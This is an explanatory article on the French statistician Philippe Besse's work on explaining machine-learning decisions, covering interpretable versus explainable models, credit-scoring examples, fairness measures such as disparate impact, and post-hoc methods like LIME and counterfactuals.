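# Philippe Besse on explaining machine learning decisions

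## Philippe Besse and the algorithms he writes about

Philippe Besse is a French statistician and emeritus professor of mathematics at the University of Toulouse and at INSA, an engineering school in the same city. Since 2017 he has written about algorithms that learn from past cases and help decide whether a person gets a loan, a job or bail, and about how much of those decisions anyone can explain. He wrote several of these texts with the jurist Céline Castets-Renard. The texts cover what a reader can see in a given kind of statistical model and what European and French law requires of those who use it.

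Besse came to the subject after a long career in other parts of statistics. His entry in MaRDI, a German index of mathematical research, lists papers from 1982 onwards, several of them on principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. The computer science bibliography dblp lists later work on biological data and a 2014 text on statistics and big data.

### From a public debate to the AI Act

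A public debate prompted Besse to write about explanation. A French law of 2016 required CNIL, the national data protection authority, to organise discussion of the ethical questions that digital technology raises. CNIL chose algorithms as the topic and opened the debate on 23 January 2017, as its *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017) records. Besse and co-authors sent in a contribution. He also gave talks that spring, including *Loyauté des Décisions Algorithmiques* (2017) at his institute in May. His slides for a June workshop, *Éthique & Numérique* (2017), already divide the subject into explainability, quality of prediction, and bias.

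That division carries over into the main joint text, *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* (2018), in which Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues reworked one section of the CNIL contribution for the journal *Statistique et Société*. The other two authors, Aurélien Garivier and Jean-Michel Loubes, are statisticians. An English version is titled *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?* In 2020 Besse, Castets-Renard and a third author, Besse Patin, followed it with an article in the same journal on the legal and ethical implications of AI algorithms in health. Besse later cited that article on the risk that a model is less reliable for groups under-represented in its data.

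Besse then wrote two texts alone. In *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA* (2021), he used a credit score to show what an audit of a learned model can and cannot find. His 2022 article, *Conformité Européenne des Systèmes d'IA*, discussed the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and the statistical tools a designer could use to comply with it.

Since then he seems to have published no further scholarly article on explanation, only remarks in the press. In June 2023 he and five others signed *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !*, an opinion piece in *Le Point* against the term "artificial intelligence" in legal texts. It begins with a job applicant who loses out after recruiters use selection software, and the signatories describe the models behind such choices as often opaque. In May 2024 Besnier, Besse and Duquesne published *Intelligence artificielle*, an opinion piece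 in *La Croix* that called AI algorithms black boxes whose decisions cannot be explained. They meant text and image generators as well as risk scores. The three do not argue for this claim, which is stronger than what Besse says in his articles, where he describes several partial ways to explain an opaque model.

### Which decisions

In their 2018 paper, Besse and colleagues consider only decisions that affect people in daily life: access to banking and insurance, health, employment, justice and policing. Each decision follows from a forecast, for example that a borrower will default or that a prisoner will reoffend. They leave out reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward (their example is AlphaGo, which plays Go), and the sequential algorithms common in online shops, where they think less is at stake. They also leave out data confidentiality and competition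 law.

In 2021 Besse left conscious machines, the technological singularity, job losses and mass surveillance out of his discussion. In 2022 he also left out expert systems, whose rules specialists write by hand, although he observed that interest in them has revived because they can list the rules that led to an answer. Programs that calculate taxes or benefits from fixed rules are also outside his main subject. He added, however, that fixed rules can put a group at a disadvantage too, and that when they are complex enough, the statistical tools used for learned models can help to examine them.

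### How a learned rule decides about a loan

Suppose a bank has records of *n* past borrowers. For each one, it knows the values of *p* variables, such as income, age and hours worked, and whether the person repaid. In Besse's notation, the variables are X₁ to Xₚ and the outcome is Y. Statistical learning means fitting a rule that links the X values to Y, so that it predicts new cases with the least average error. For a new applicant, the rule gives a score, say a 0.62 probability of repayment. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so this applicant gets the loan if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a higher one means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid.

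Besse describes the prediction as a combination of the outcomes of similar people in the past. This is literally true of a nearest-neighbour rule but only loosely true of a regression, which fits a single set of weights to all past cases at once. His underlying point still applies to both methods, which learn only from past cases and assume that new applicants come from the same population.

The bank also needs to know how often the rule is wrong. Testing it on the records used for fitting gives a poor estimate, because a flexible enough rule can memorise them, so analysts keep some cases back. In his 2022 example, Besse randomly split 45,000 people from a 1994 US census into 29,000 to fit the models, 8,000 to tune their settings and 8,000 to measure the final error. The models predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, as a stand-in for being able to repay a loan.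 Nobody in the data applies for a loan, and Besse calls it a toy example. It can show how models behave, but it provides little evidence about real lending.

Besse warns that measured error can mislead in two ways. A random slice of the same database is too easy a test, because data in real use have defects that the cleaned database lacks. An average can also mislead when the event is rare. If one borrower in a hundred defaults, a useless rule that predicts no defaults is wrong only one per cent of the time.

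### Four models, two of them readable

*Logistic regression* multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(repays) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ))

The sign of a weight shows whether the variable helps or hurts the applicant, and its size shows by how much. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends exactly when the sum inside the brackets is above zero, so a loan officer can go through the sum term by term. In his 2017 slides, Besse illustrated this kind of interpretation with a plain linear model that forecasts tomorrow's ozone from today's ozone and weather readings. Both ozone concentrations are on a logarithmic scale, and today's has a coefficient of 0.35. Ten per cent more ozone today therefore raises the forecast by about three per cent if the other readings stay the same.

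A *decision tree* makes a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000 and, if so, whether they have held their job for more than two years. Each chain ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction for everyone who reaches it. The path to the leaf is the reason for the decision, and the bank can state it in a letter to the applicant.

*A random forest* consists of hundreds of such trees. The computer grows each tree on a different random sample of past cases, considers only a random subset of the variables at each split, and then averages the trees' predictions or takes their majority vote. Each tree still has a path, but the applicant's score combines hundreds of paths with different variables and cut-offs, so no short list of conditions reproduces it.

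*A neural network* is built from artificial neurons that are readable on their own. A neuron of the type in Besse's slides is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A network places many neurons side by side in a layer and feeds their outputs into the next layer, so thousands or even millions of weights stand between the applicant's income and the score. An individual weight then no longer has a meaning in terms of income or age. Whether a higher income helps, and by how much, can depend on the values of all the other variables.

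This dependence makes a model opaque in Besse's sense, meaning that a reader cannot work out the reason for a result from its parameters. In 2021 Besse exempted only elementary linear models and binary decision trees. A year later he added that even these must stay reasonable in size, measured by variables and interactions for linear models and by leaves for trees, but he gave no figure for "reasonable". A tree with several hundred leaves is readable in principle, and any one path through it is short, but few people could describe how the whole tree works.

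### Explaining and predicting

In their 2018 paper, Besse and colleagues describe how this opacity arose. After Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s, they write, statisticians mainly wanted to explain. They tested whether a drug works, compared the yields of seeds, or showed that tobacco affects health, and used statistical tests to control the risk of error. From the late 1990s, researchers in several disciplines developed algorithms for prediction, including forests and deep neural networks. Besse and colleagues say that for these algorithms only the quality of the prediction matters, and no longer the influence of a factor.

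This history is simplified, and the authors note that one linear model can serve both aims. Besse's 2021 text is more exact. He distinguishes the error of claiming that a factor has an influence when it has none, which a test guards against, from that of making a bad decision because a forecast failed. He also distinguishes predictions that must come with an account of how each variable acts on the outcome from those where the forecast alone is enough. In both cases, according to Besse, the analyst selects the model with the smallest prediction error. A bank that selects this way will therefore end up with a readable model only if one happens to have the smallest error, or if somebody required readability beforehand.

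In the joint article, Besse and his co-authors go further, saying that a learned model comes out of the data with no analysis afterwards, whereas a scientific theory must be tested by an experiment designed for that purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the article's insistence on independent test data. They probably mean that measuring error rates doesn't examine the content of the rule, which is true. Besse was calmer in his 2017 slides, where he called the change one of method, not epistemology, and cited Kepler, presumably because Kepler also drew his laws from tables of observations.

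### Three demands on a decision

How, then, should anyone judge a decision that rests on a forecast? Besse and colleagues make three demands:

- It must avoid discriminatory bias against minorities and groups that the law protects.
- Even if it is statistical, a human must take responsibility for it, account for it and explain it in a way the other person understands, as a doctor does with a patient.
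- It must be as right as possible in the interest of the person, the community or both, and so must come from the best prediction available. (The French text speaks of a better *prévision*; the English version has "a better decision", which loses the point.)

Removing the protected variable does not prevent discrimination, because other variables carry the same information. Besse measured this in his census example using disparate impact, the rate of favourable decisions in the protected group divided by the rate in the other group. A value of 1 means equal rates. Logistic regression gave a disparate impact of 0.25 for women relative to men, and 0.27 after he removed sex from the variables.

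An algorithm can also pass one test of fairness and fail another. The 2018 paper discusses COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. Its maker pointed out that scores and overall error rates, some 30 to 40 per cent, were similar for black and white people. The news organisation ProPublica counted false alarms, meaning people with a high score who were not arrested again within two years. In Besse's 2017 slides, the false alarm rate is 45 per cent for African Americans and 25 per cent for whites. Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a score that is fair by the maker's criteria must produce unequal false alarm rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. The large overall error makes the gap worse.

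The demand for the best prediction also concerns error. Besse and his co-authors note that a 30 per cent error rate matters little when Netflix suggests a film but a great deal when a court is considering a prisoner's release. They want those who use such systems to publish error rates, as French pollsters must do for surveys. More data does not always lower the error rate. Besse explains that a larger sample makes the estimate of an average more precise, roughly in proportion to the square root of *n*, but the forecast for one individual can still be wrong because of factors the variables don't capture. He is therefore most doubtful about forecasts of whether a single person will buy, default or turn violent.

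Opaque models call into question the demand for a human who answers for a decision and explains it. Besse and colleagues argue that if a recruiter cannot say why the software ranked a candidate low, he can hide behind the algorithm and nobody takes responsibility. In their view, an explanation requires knowledge of the field, such as medicine, lending or criminal justice, and of the properties and limits of the algorithm that produced the score, so putting a person's name on the decision would not be enough.

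## Interpretable and explainable decisions, and what a readable model costs

Besse and colleagues call an algorithm's decision *interpretable* if a person can account for it explicitly from known characteristics of the case, by linking the values of certain variables to their effect on the forecast and therefore the decision. They call it *explainable* if a person can only identify the variables that contributed most, and perhaps quantify their importance. "Explainable" is therefore the weaker term, although everyday usage might suggest otherwise.

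An invented loan score shows the difference. Suppose a bank computes

z = −3 + 0.1 × (income in thousands of euros) − 1.5 (only if the applicant has defaulted before)

and lends when z is above 0. An applicant with an income of 35,000 euros and a past default gets −3 + 3.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the bank refuses. Each term states its own effect. The loan officer can tell her that the default cost her 1.5 points, that she would have scored 0.5 and got the loan without it, and that with the default on file she needs an income above 45,000. This decision is interpretable.

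Now suppose the officer sees only a ranking, in which income counted most and the default came second. The ranking is accurate, since income moved the score by 3.5 points and the default by 1.5. But the applicant would probably conclude that she earns too little, when in fact her income raised the score and the default lowered it. Percentages such as "income 70 per cent, default 30 per cent" would leave out the direction too. The order also depends on the point of comparison. Compared with an average applicant who earns 40,000 and has never defaulted, her income lowers her score by half a point and the default lowers it by 1.5, so the default comes first.

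### Other uses of the two words

Besse later used these terms differently. In *European Compliance of AI Systems* (2022), his article on the draft AI Act, he calls linear models and trees "explainable", although they would be "interpretable" in the 2018 text. Two other French authors, Maël Pégny and Issam Ibnouhsein, who also wrote about transparency in 2018, treat intelligibility and explicability as properties of the program itself and separate them from fairness and loyalty, which depend on how people use it. Many computer scientists distinguish the terms by method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), for example, reserves "interpretable" for models that are transparent by design and uses "post-hoc explainability" when a separate method approximates a finished model.

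The choice of words matters when a bank promises "interpretable decisions". Suppose its model is opaque, and a separate program fits a small linear formula that imitates the model for applicants similar to a woman who was refused. The formula links her income to a score, so the wording of the 2018 definition seems to cover it. Billa and colleagues consider it only an approximation that may not reflect how the model reached its result, so under their definition the bank would have broken its promise.

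### Opacity and responsibility

Besse and colleagues attribute opacity to non-linear effects and interactions between variables. A high value of one variable can move the decision in either direction, depending on another variable that nobody can identify or on a complicated combination of several variables.

In the invented score, suppose that each extra thousand euros of income adds 0.1 for employees but subtracts 0.05 for people who became self-employed last year. The effect of income then depends on the applicant's job. One such interaction leaves the score readable, because the bank can write out a formula for each group. A short decision tree is also readable, even though it is full of interactions. A model becomes hard to read when it has too many of them. Twenty variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a random forest can use any of these combinations.

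An opaque model gives a recruiter who cannot explain a ranking an excuse. The co-authors write that people once blamed the computer and now blame the algorithm. But opacity doesn't remove responsibility. A doctor can answer for a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands by pointing to the trials. Besse accepted something similar in 2022. When a diagnosis depends on too many factors to explain, he wants the doctor to know the risk of error and tell the patient, so that the patient's consent is informed. A loan officer can also blame a readable model, such as a scorecard, but the applicant or a court can check that excuse.

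### A choice for each sector

Besse and colleagues call the balance between quality of explanation and quality of prediction a social choice, rather than one for engineers to make. They think how much accuracy society should give up for an explainable decision depends on the field, because medicine and marketing call for different treatment, and they suggest that this would favour separate rules for each sector. In medicine, they write, an opaque model would be hard to accept unless its predictions were clearly better.

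They attach two conditions. The opaque model must predict better, and these two qualities must be the main ones at stake. COMPAS, the American reoffending score, fails the first condition. Their article cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which people with no legal expertise, questioned online, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. A linear model with only two variables also did about as well, so a court would have gained no accuracy by choosing COMPAS over a readable model.

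In 2022 Besse gave a reason to expect readable models to perform worse in other settings. When many variables interact, with non-linear effects and feedback loops, as in living organisms, a simple model leaves out too much and performs badly. On this view, such systems are hard to explain even before an algorithm is used to model them.

### The census experiment

In his census example, Besse measured how much accuracy a readable model loses. Logistic regression was right for 84 per cent of the people held out for testing, and a random forest for 86 per cent. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right for about 75 per cent, because only about a quarter of the people in the file earn more than 50,000 dollars. A decision tree with about a hundred leaves also beat the regression, but few customers could use a tree that size. When Besse penalised the number of leaves until about ten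 remained, the tree's accuracy fell to the regression's level.

The models also differed in how they treated women. In the data, 11.6 per cent of women and 31.5 per cent of men had a high income, and Besse puts the disparate impact at 0.38. The forest roughly reproduced this inequality, at 0.36, but the regression worsened it, to 0.25, and the confidence intervals for the data and the regression do not overlap. So a readable model can be less fair than an opaque one. The 2018 article's second condition fails here, because fairness is at stake as well as explanation and accuracy. The 0.5 threshold is probably part of the reason for the regression's result. Few women in the file have a high income, so a cruder model seldom gives a woman a probability above 0.5.

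Besse then found that the small tree was wrong about 7.9 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men. Among people with a low income, it wrongly predicted a high one for 8.1 per cent of men and 1.6 per cent of women. If a bank gave loans to people predicted to have a high income, low-income men would be about five times as likely as low-income women to get one by mistake. Among people with a high income, the tree wrongly predicted a low one for 41 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men, but this difference was not statistically significant. Besse concludes that a bank using this tree would take more risks for men, although its forecasts about men are worse.

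To correct this, he trained a separate tree for each sex and lowered the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.2. He chose that value on separate validation data so that mistaken approvals became about equally common for both sexes. (For a pair of forests, 0.3 was enough.) The change also narrowed the gaps between the sexes in overall error rates and favourable decisions.

Besse prefers this small tree with its lower threshold to the more accurate forest because a loan officer can explain it to a customer, it spreads the bank's risk-taking more evenly between the sexes, and no man loses a loan to make room for a woman. Under an American rule of thumb for hiring, an employer must justify itself when disparate impact falls below 0.8, and a company that used a forest could not justify its decisions from the model's parameters. Besse's solution is less accurate and leads the bank to make more mistaken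 loans to women, but he thinks it gives the bank an argument for its public image.

The lower threshold is harder to defend than the small tree. A woman with a forecast of 0.3 gets the loan and a man with the same forecast does not, so an honest explanation to him would have to mention his sex. The 2018 article quotes the French criminal code, which lists sex among the forbidden grounds for refusing someone a service. Besse calls his correction a dose of positive discrimination and treats the decision to correct such a bias as political.

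We cannot tell from the experiment how much a real bank would lose. A "mistaken loan" here goes to someone with a modest income, who might well have repaid it. The two-point gap comes from one old dataset, and a bank's own data might show no gap, or a larger one. The only readable models Besse reports are logistic regression and binary trees.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that readable models are generally less accurate on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like a bank's records. Her paper *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) responds to Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests. Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex methods. In the same paper he described what he called the Rashomon effect: many different models often fit a dataset about equally well.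 Rudin argues that this effect undermines his claim about accuracy.

Her argument starts from noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict defaults perfectly. Noise makes complex models perform worse on new cases, so analysts tend to choose simpler ones, and a larger share of these are about equally good. Since simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, a large set of good models is likely to include some that a person can read. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the share of all candidate models that perform nearly as well as the best, and showed that noisier data lead to a larger share because of how analysts train their models.

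The argument does not cover image recognition, which has little noise of this kind because a photograph of a chair always has the same correct label. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate there. For lending, by contrast, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on test data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

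Rudin also means more by "simple" than Besse's two kinds of readable model. She considers plain linear models too simple for most problems, along with trees from Breiman's own 1984 method, which chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer programs search for the best small tree. She also includes generalised additive models, which replace each weight with a curve:

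z = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

With a curve for age, the predicted risk of reoffending can fall as people get older and then level off, which a single weight cannot capture. A reader can look up each value's contribution on its curve, so such a model's decisions are interpretable in the 2018 sense. Rudin's argument is therefore compatible with Besse's two-point gap, because she would expect a linear model to do worse and would look for a better readable model before giving up on readability.

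Besse's doubts about forecasts for individuals support Rudin's case, because the factors missing from the data are what Rudin calls noise. His argument that a complex world needs a complex model applies only where the data contain enough information to learn the complexity, and by his own account data about borrowers, job candidates and prisoners often lack that information.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

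Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had reported a past heart attack. They measured how often a model gives a random person who reported a heart attack a higher score than a random person who did not, which is 0.5 for guessing. Logistic regression reached 0.8405, a readable additive model 0.8430 and the best opaque model 0.8440. Removing two variables that reveal an existing heart diagnosis lowered every model's result by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between the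 models.

The same study tested a remedy like Besse's. With one threshold for everybody, the additive model found 75 per cent of women's heart attacks and 89 per cent of men's. Separate thresholds for the sexes reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to about one, and did the same for an opaque model, so this correction does not require a readable model. Readability did help Bin Tareaf and colleagues trace the gap, because they could see that sex acted on the score together with age, general health and smoking. They closed the gap just as well by editing the model's curves and adjusting the baseline score for each sex. Deleting the sex terms alone left a gap of about four points. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes another option. When many models predict equally well, an analyst can choose a fairer one without losing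 accuracy.

Results from lending are less favourable to the simplest readable models. Logistic regression is still the norm in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). The paper also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which ensembles such as forests gained 0.03 to 0.05 on the measure used in the heart study. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Large neural networks already trained on many other tables, most of them artificial, had the best average results. Their advantage was greatest where the bank had few records or few defaults.

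*Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a general ranking of 37 methods on 51 datasets, in which the best linear model had an average rank of 31 and the best opaque model an average rank of 4. A ranking leaves out the margin between methods, so a model that always lost by a tenth of a point would rank just as badly. These comparisons are evidence against linear models, which Rudin does not defend. Baesens and colleagues themselves note that several newer readable methods for credit are often only slightly less accurate.

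*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network built to be readable. On a dataset labelled AD, apparently the census file Besse uses, it performed slightly worse than a random forest. It beat the other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested.

A bank that wants to invoke the trade-off should therefore first show that it exists in its own data, with an additive model and an optimised tree among the models it tests. The bank would have to try several readable methods, because Billa and colleagues compared sixteen on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking among those used for classification. The methods that search for very short rules also took much longer to train.

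Some recent models make it less clear what a readable model is. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, start from an opaque network and fit one linear formula to its predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the network to find similar past cases and fit a correction to the formula. The corrected formula makes the prediction, so its terms add up exactly to the score. The method's accuracy was 1.1 percentage points below that of a leading opaque model over 386 tests.

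A loan decision from this formula literally meets the 2018 definition of interpretable, because each value has a stated effect on the score. But the weights change between applicants, and the terms do not show why the network selected those past cases or how it produced the weights. A refused applicant could learn exactly how much her income counted, but not why it counted for less than her neighbour's.

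## Explaining a model and explaining one decision

In their 2018 article, Besse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. A *general explanation* describes how a model works over all cases, such as how a bank's model treats applicants. An *individual explanation* gives the reasons for the model's result in one case, such as why it turned down a particular applicant. The distinction comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), an article on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

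The distinction affects when a lender can give each explanation. Before anyone applies, it can state which data its score uses and how the score affects the interest rate. It can tell an applicant what score she got, which of her data counted and how much only after it has scored her. Besse and colleagues therefore hold that an individual explanation can only come after the decision. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception that the 2018 article leaves out. If a lender publishes a simple or linear model in full, applicants can in principle work out the reasons beforehand. For example, an applicant who had the formula for the invented loan score above could calculate before applying that she would be refused.

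Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), reject a strict separation between explaining a model and explaining one decision. They point out that a finished model is generally deterministic, so the same data always produce the same score. A complete explanation of the model, combined with an applicant's data, therefore also explains the decision about her. This works for a small decision tree. For a random forest, a complete explanation consists of hundreds of trees, and working through them reproduces the score without giving the applicant a reason she could use. Selbst and Powles accept that many learned models can't be explained in either way. The methods Besse discusses give only partial explanations, and for these the distinction holds. An applicant who learns that income matters most on average still doesn't know whether her own income helped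 her.

### Who needs the explanation

In 2022 Besse also sorted explanations by the person who receives them. The *designer* builds the model. The *user* is the professional who works with it, such as a loan officer, a doctor or a judge. The *affected person* is the customer, patient or defendant whose case the user decides.

Designers need general explanations to check that a model is reliable, but they also need individual ones. If a model gets a case badly wrong, the designer looks for the cause, which may be that the training data contain too few people of that kind. The designer can then add such cases and retrain the model. Besse says users should know as much as possible about what explanations the system allows, so that they can pass them on. What users tell the affected person then depends on their professional ethics, commercial interest or legal duties. A bank may have little commercial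 interest in telling a customer exactly why it refused her, so this arrangement protects her poorly when she has most reason to ask.

Besse, Besse-Patin and Castets-Renard (2020), in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Health Field*, instead group the doctor with the patient. The engineer must understand in which circumstances a diagnostic program fails and why, while the doctor and patient care about how often it is wrong.

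### General explanations of an opaque model

When a model is readable, Besse and colleagues think the person affected by a decision can and should receive the model's coefficients or, for a decision tree, the sequence of rules. An opaque model needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training. Most of the general methods Besse names change the data and record how the model's results change.

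The oldest of them shuffles one variable at a time. Suppose a forest is right about 90 per cent of the applicants held back for testing. The analyst shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, and runs the forest again. If it is right about only 82 per cent this time, income has an importance of eight points. The analyst puts the incomes back and repeats this for every other variable. The result is a ranking with amounts, which is what the 2018 article means by "explainable". The ranking does not show whether a high income raises or lowers an applicant's chances.

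The ranking can also mislead when variables overlap. If the file contains both salary and household income, shuffling the salaries reduces accuracy only slightly, because household income carries much of the same information. Both variables may then look unimportant, although the forest relies heavily on the information they share. Shuffling also creates impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, which the model was not trained on.

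Bachoc and colleagues, a group that includes Loubes, one of the 2018 co-authors, developed a method that does show direction. They create a test sample that is almost the same as the original except that the average of one variable is higher or lower, and then look at how the model's decisions change overall. One way to build such a sample is to keep every record but give record *i* a weight proportional to

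e^(λxᵢ)

where xᵢ is the person's income and the analyst chooses λ to reach the average they want. Take three applicants with incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 euros, and a model that lends only to the third. To raise the average from 30,000 to 33,000, the weights must change from a third each to about 19, 31 and 49 per cent. The approval rate rises from 33 to 49 per cent, so a higher average income goes with more loans.

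All the people in this sample are real, which is an advantage over shuffling. But people with higher incomes also tend to be older and have steadier jobs, so the new weights increase the share of people with these characteristics as well. The sixteen extra points therefore can't be credited to income alone.

Besse's 2022 article adds two more options. *Sobol indices* measure how much of the variation in scores goes with one variable:

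Sⱼ = Var(E[score | xⱼ]) / Var(score)

For income, the analyst takes the average score at each income level and calculates how much of the total variation in the scores these averages account for. The analyst can instead train a small tree or linear formula to imitate the opaque model's decisions. If the tree agrees with the model for 95 per cent of applicants, it is a fair summary of what the bank does, but for the other 5 per cent its rules give the opposite decision to the bank's.

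### A simple model around one case

LIME, a program that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, imitates the opaque model only in the neighbourhood of one case. For a loan applicant it works roughly as follows:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of her record.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy and notes the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to her real record.
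4. It fits a linear formula to the scores, and the signs and sizes of the coefficients show what helps or hurts her.

In symbols, if f is the opaque model, zᵢ a copy and kᵢ its weight, LIME looks for a simple formula g that makes this sum small:

Σ kᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

Besse and colleagues first present LIME as an aid to understanding a model in general, then recommend local approximation again for individual decisions. It can serve both purposes because explaining one decision can uncover a fault in the whole model, as their best-known example shows. An image classifier labelled a husky as a wolf. When the researchers looked for the pixels that had led to this result, they found the snow behind the dog. The wolves in the training pictures had all stood on snow, so snow was the surest sign of a wolf.

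A designer can act on this by adding photos of wolves without snow and huskies in snow to the training data. The example is easy, though, because anybody can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. If a local formula shows that an applicant's postcode lowered her score, a loan officer can't tell from that whether the postcode reflects a real risk of default or an accident of the training data.

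Besse and colleagues warn that such an approximation has no meaning outside its neighbourhood. Suppose that a model's forecast of repayment depends on age in this way:

f(age) = 0.8 − 0.0005 × (age − 50)²

A 30-year-old gets a predicted probability of 0.6, and each extra year raises it by about two percentage points. A 60-year-old gets 0.75, and each extra year lowers it by about one point. Both local explanations are correct, but if the bank used the first one for the 60-year-old, it would predict a probability of 1.2, which is impossible.

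A local formula can also be unstable for a single applicant, because the same forest can yield different explanations depending on how far somebody chose to let the altered copies vary. A forest's score moves in steps, since each tree only checks whether a value is above or below a cut-off. For example, the score might jump at an income of 30,000 euros and be flat on either side, while the applicant earns 29,500. If the altered copies stay within 400 euros of her income, the formula gives income no effect. If they range over 2,000 euros, it gives income a large effect.

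### What would have changed the decision

For an individual decision, Besse and colleagues want to find the variable whose change would reverse the result, such as the income an applicant would need to get the loan. Besse's 2022 article refers to a list of *counterfactual* examples, the closest situations in which the model would have decided the other way. If x is the applicant's record and t is the threshold for a loan, the program searches for the altered record x′ closest to x that has a score of at least t.

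Besse says only that these situations are closest "in a certain sense", but the explanation an applicant gets depends on how closeness is measured. Perhaps she would have got the loan with 6,000 euros more income, or with two more years in her job. To say which is closer, somebody has to decide how much extra income counts as equal to a year in the job. The bank might prefer to mention the change that reflects best on its model, while the applicant needs one she can make. The closest change may be one she can't make, such as being younger or having a clean credit history.

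Counterfactuals have a clear advantage over local formulas because the bank can check them by running the altered record through the model and seeing whether the decision changes. This check matters if the bank takes the required income from a local approximation, as the 2018 article suggests, because the approximation may give 31,000 euros when the model's decision only changes at 33,000. With counterfactuals, the bank also doesn't have to describe the inside of the model, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consider a major legal and technical obstacle in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*.

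A counterfactual gives one change that would have been enough to reverse the decision. It leaves out the other factors that lowered the applicant's score, and it may no longer be true if the bank retrains the model before the applicant reapplies.

### The gender-swap test

Studies of discrimination have long used the same idea of changing one thing. Researchers and campaigners send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name or sex, and compare the replies. In 2018 Besse and his colleagues proposed testing algorithms in a similar way. The analyst switches the sex of everyone in the test data, runs the model again and looks for people whose decision changes. Besse and his colleagues considered such people clearly discriminated against, even if there were only a few.

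Four years later, Besse judged the test much more harshly because of his own results. Logistic regression on his census data had a disparate impact of 0.25 for women, far below equality. When he changed only the recorded sex, the figure was 0.90, which would pass the American four-fifths rule. The test missed the bias because women in the data worked fewer hours a week and held less senior posts, and these variables stood in for sex. If a woman in a junior part-time job is recorded as a man, the model still predicts a low income because the job is still junior and part-time.

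Besse concludes that such a test is completely unsuited to detecting algorithmic discrimination when other variables carry the same information. This is right for differences between groups, but the test does correctly show whether the entry for sex makes a difference when everything else is fixed. A company that adds points for being male would still fail it. To detect differences between groups, Besse relies on honest documentation of the data, the training and the model's performance. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of correcting such bias on the same census file and concluded that building a fair model can be particularly difficult when the training data are biased.

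Besse applies his result only to detecting discrimination, but it also matters for individual explanations. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman, and she asks whether her sex played a part. The bank replies that the model would have refused a man with the same record. This counterfactual is true, and a local formula would support it by giving sex a small coefficient and working hours a large one. She would reasonably conclude that the model treats women and men alike, but it approves women at a quarter of the rate for men. Only a general explanation that compares the two groups would show her this difference.

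### How far to trust these explanations

In 2022 Besse thought it far too early to advise designers on which method would satisfy the coming European rules. He pointed to a review of the field with more than 400 references, and expected research to show in time which procedures were most useful. His caution seems justified for local approximations, about which Billa and colleagues still had reservations in 2026.

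The Tech Policy Press commentary *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* goes further than Besse, arguing that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations come with no guarantee of accuracy or consistency and become less reliable as models grow more complex. This is too strong for counterfactuals, since the bank can check each one against the model itself. The objection is fair when a bank gives a customer a local formula as *the* reason for her refusal.

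Another approach is to have the system justify its own answer. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), an article for CNIL's digital innovation lab, describes a test of this approach by Jin and colleagues. Their model solved clinical cases from medical images and sometimes chose the diagnosis more accurately than physicians. But it often misread the image and gave flawed reasoning for a correct answer. A doctor who noticed the flawed reasoning might reject a correct diagnosis. These justifications differ from the methods Besse describes, but they show that a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its explanations are sound.

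The 2020 health article also makes Besse's argument that a complex reality is itself hard to explain. It describes an algorithm for medical images as complex, but no more so than what it analyses.

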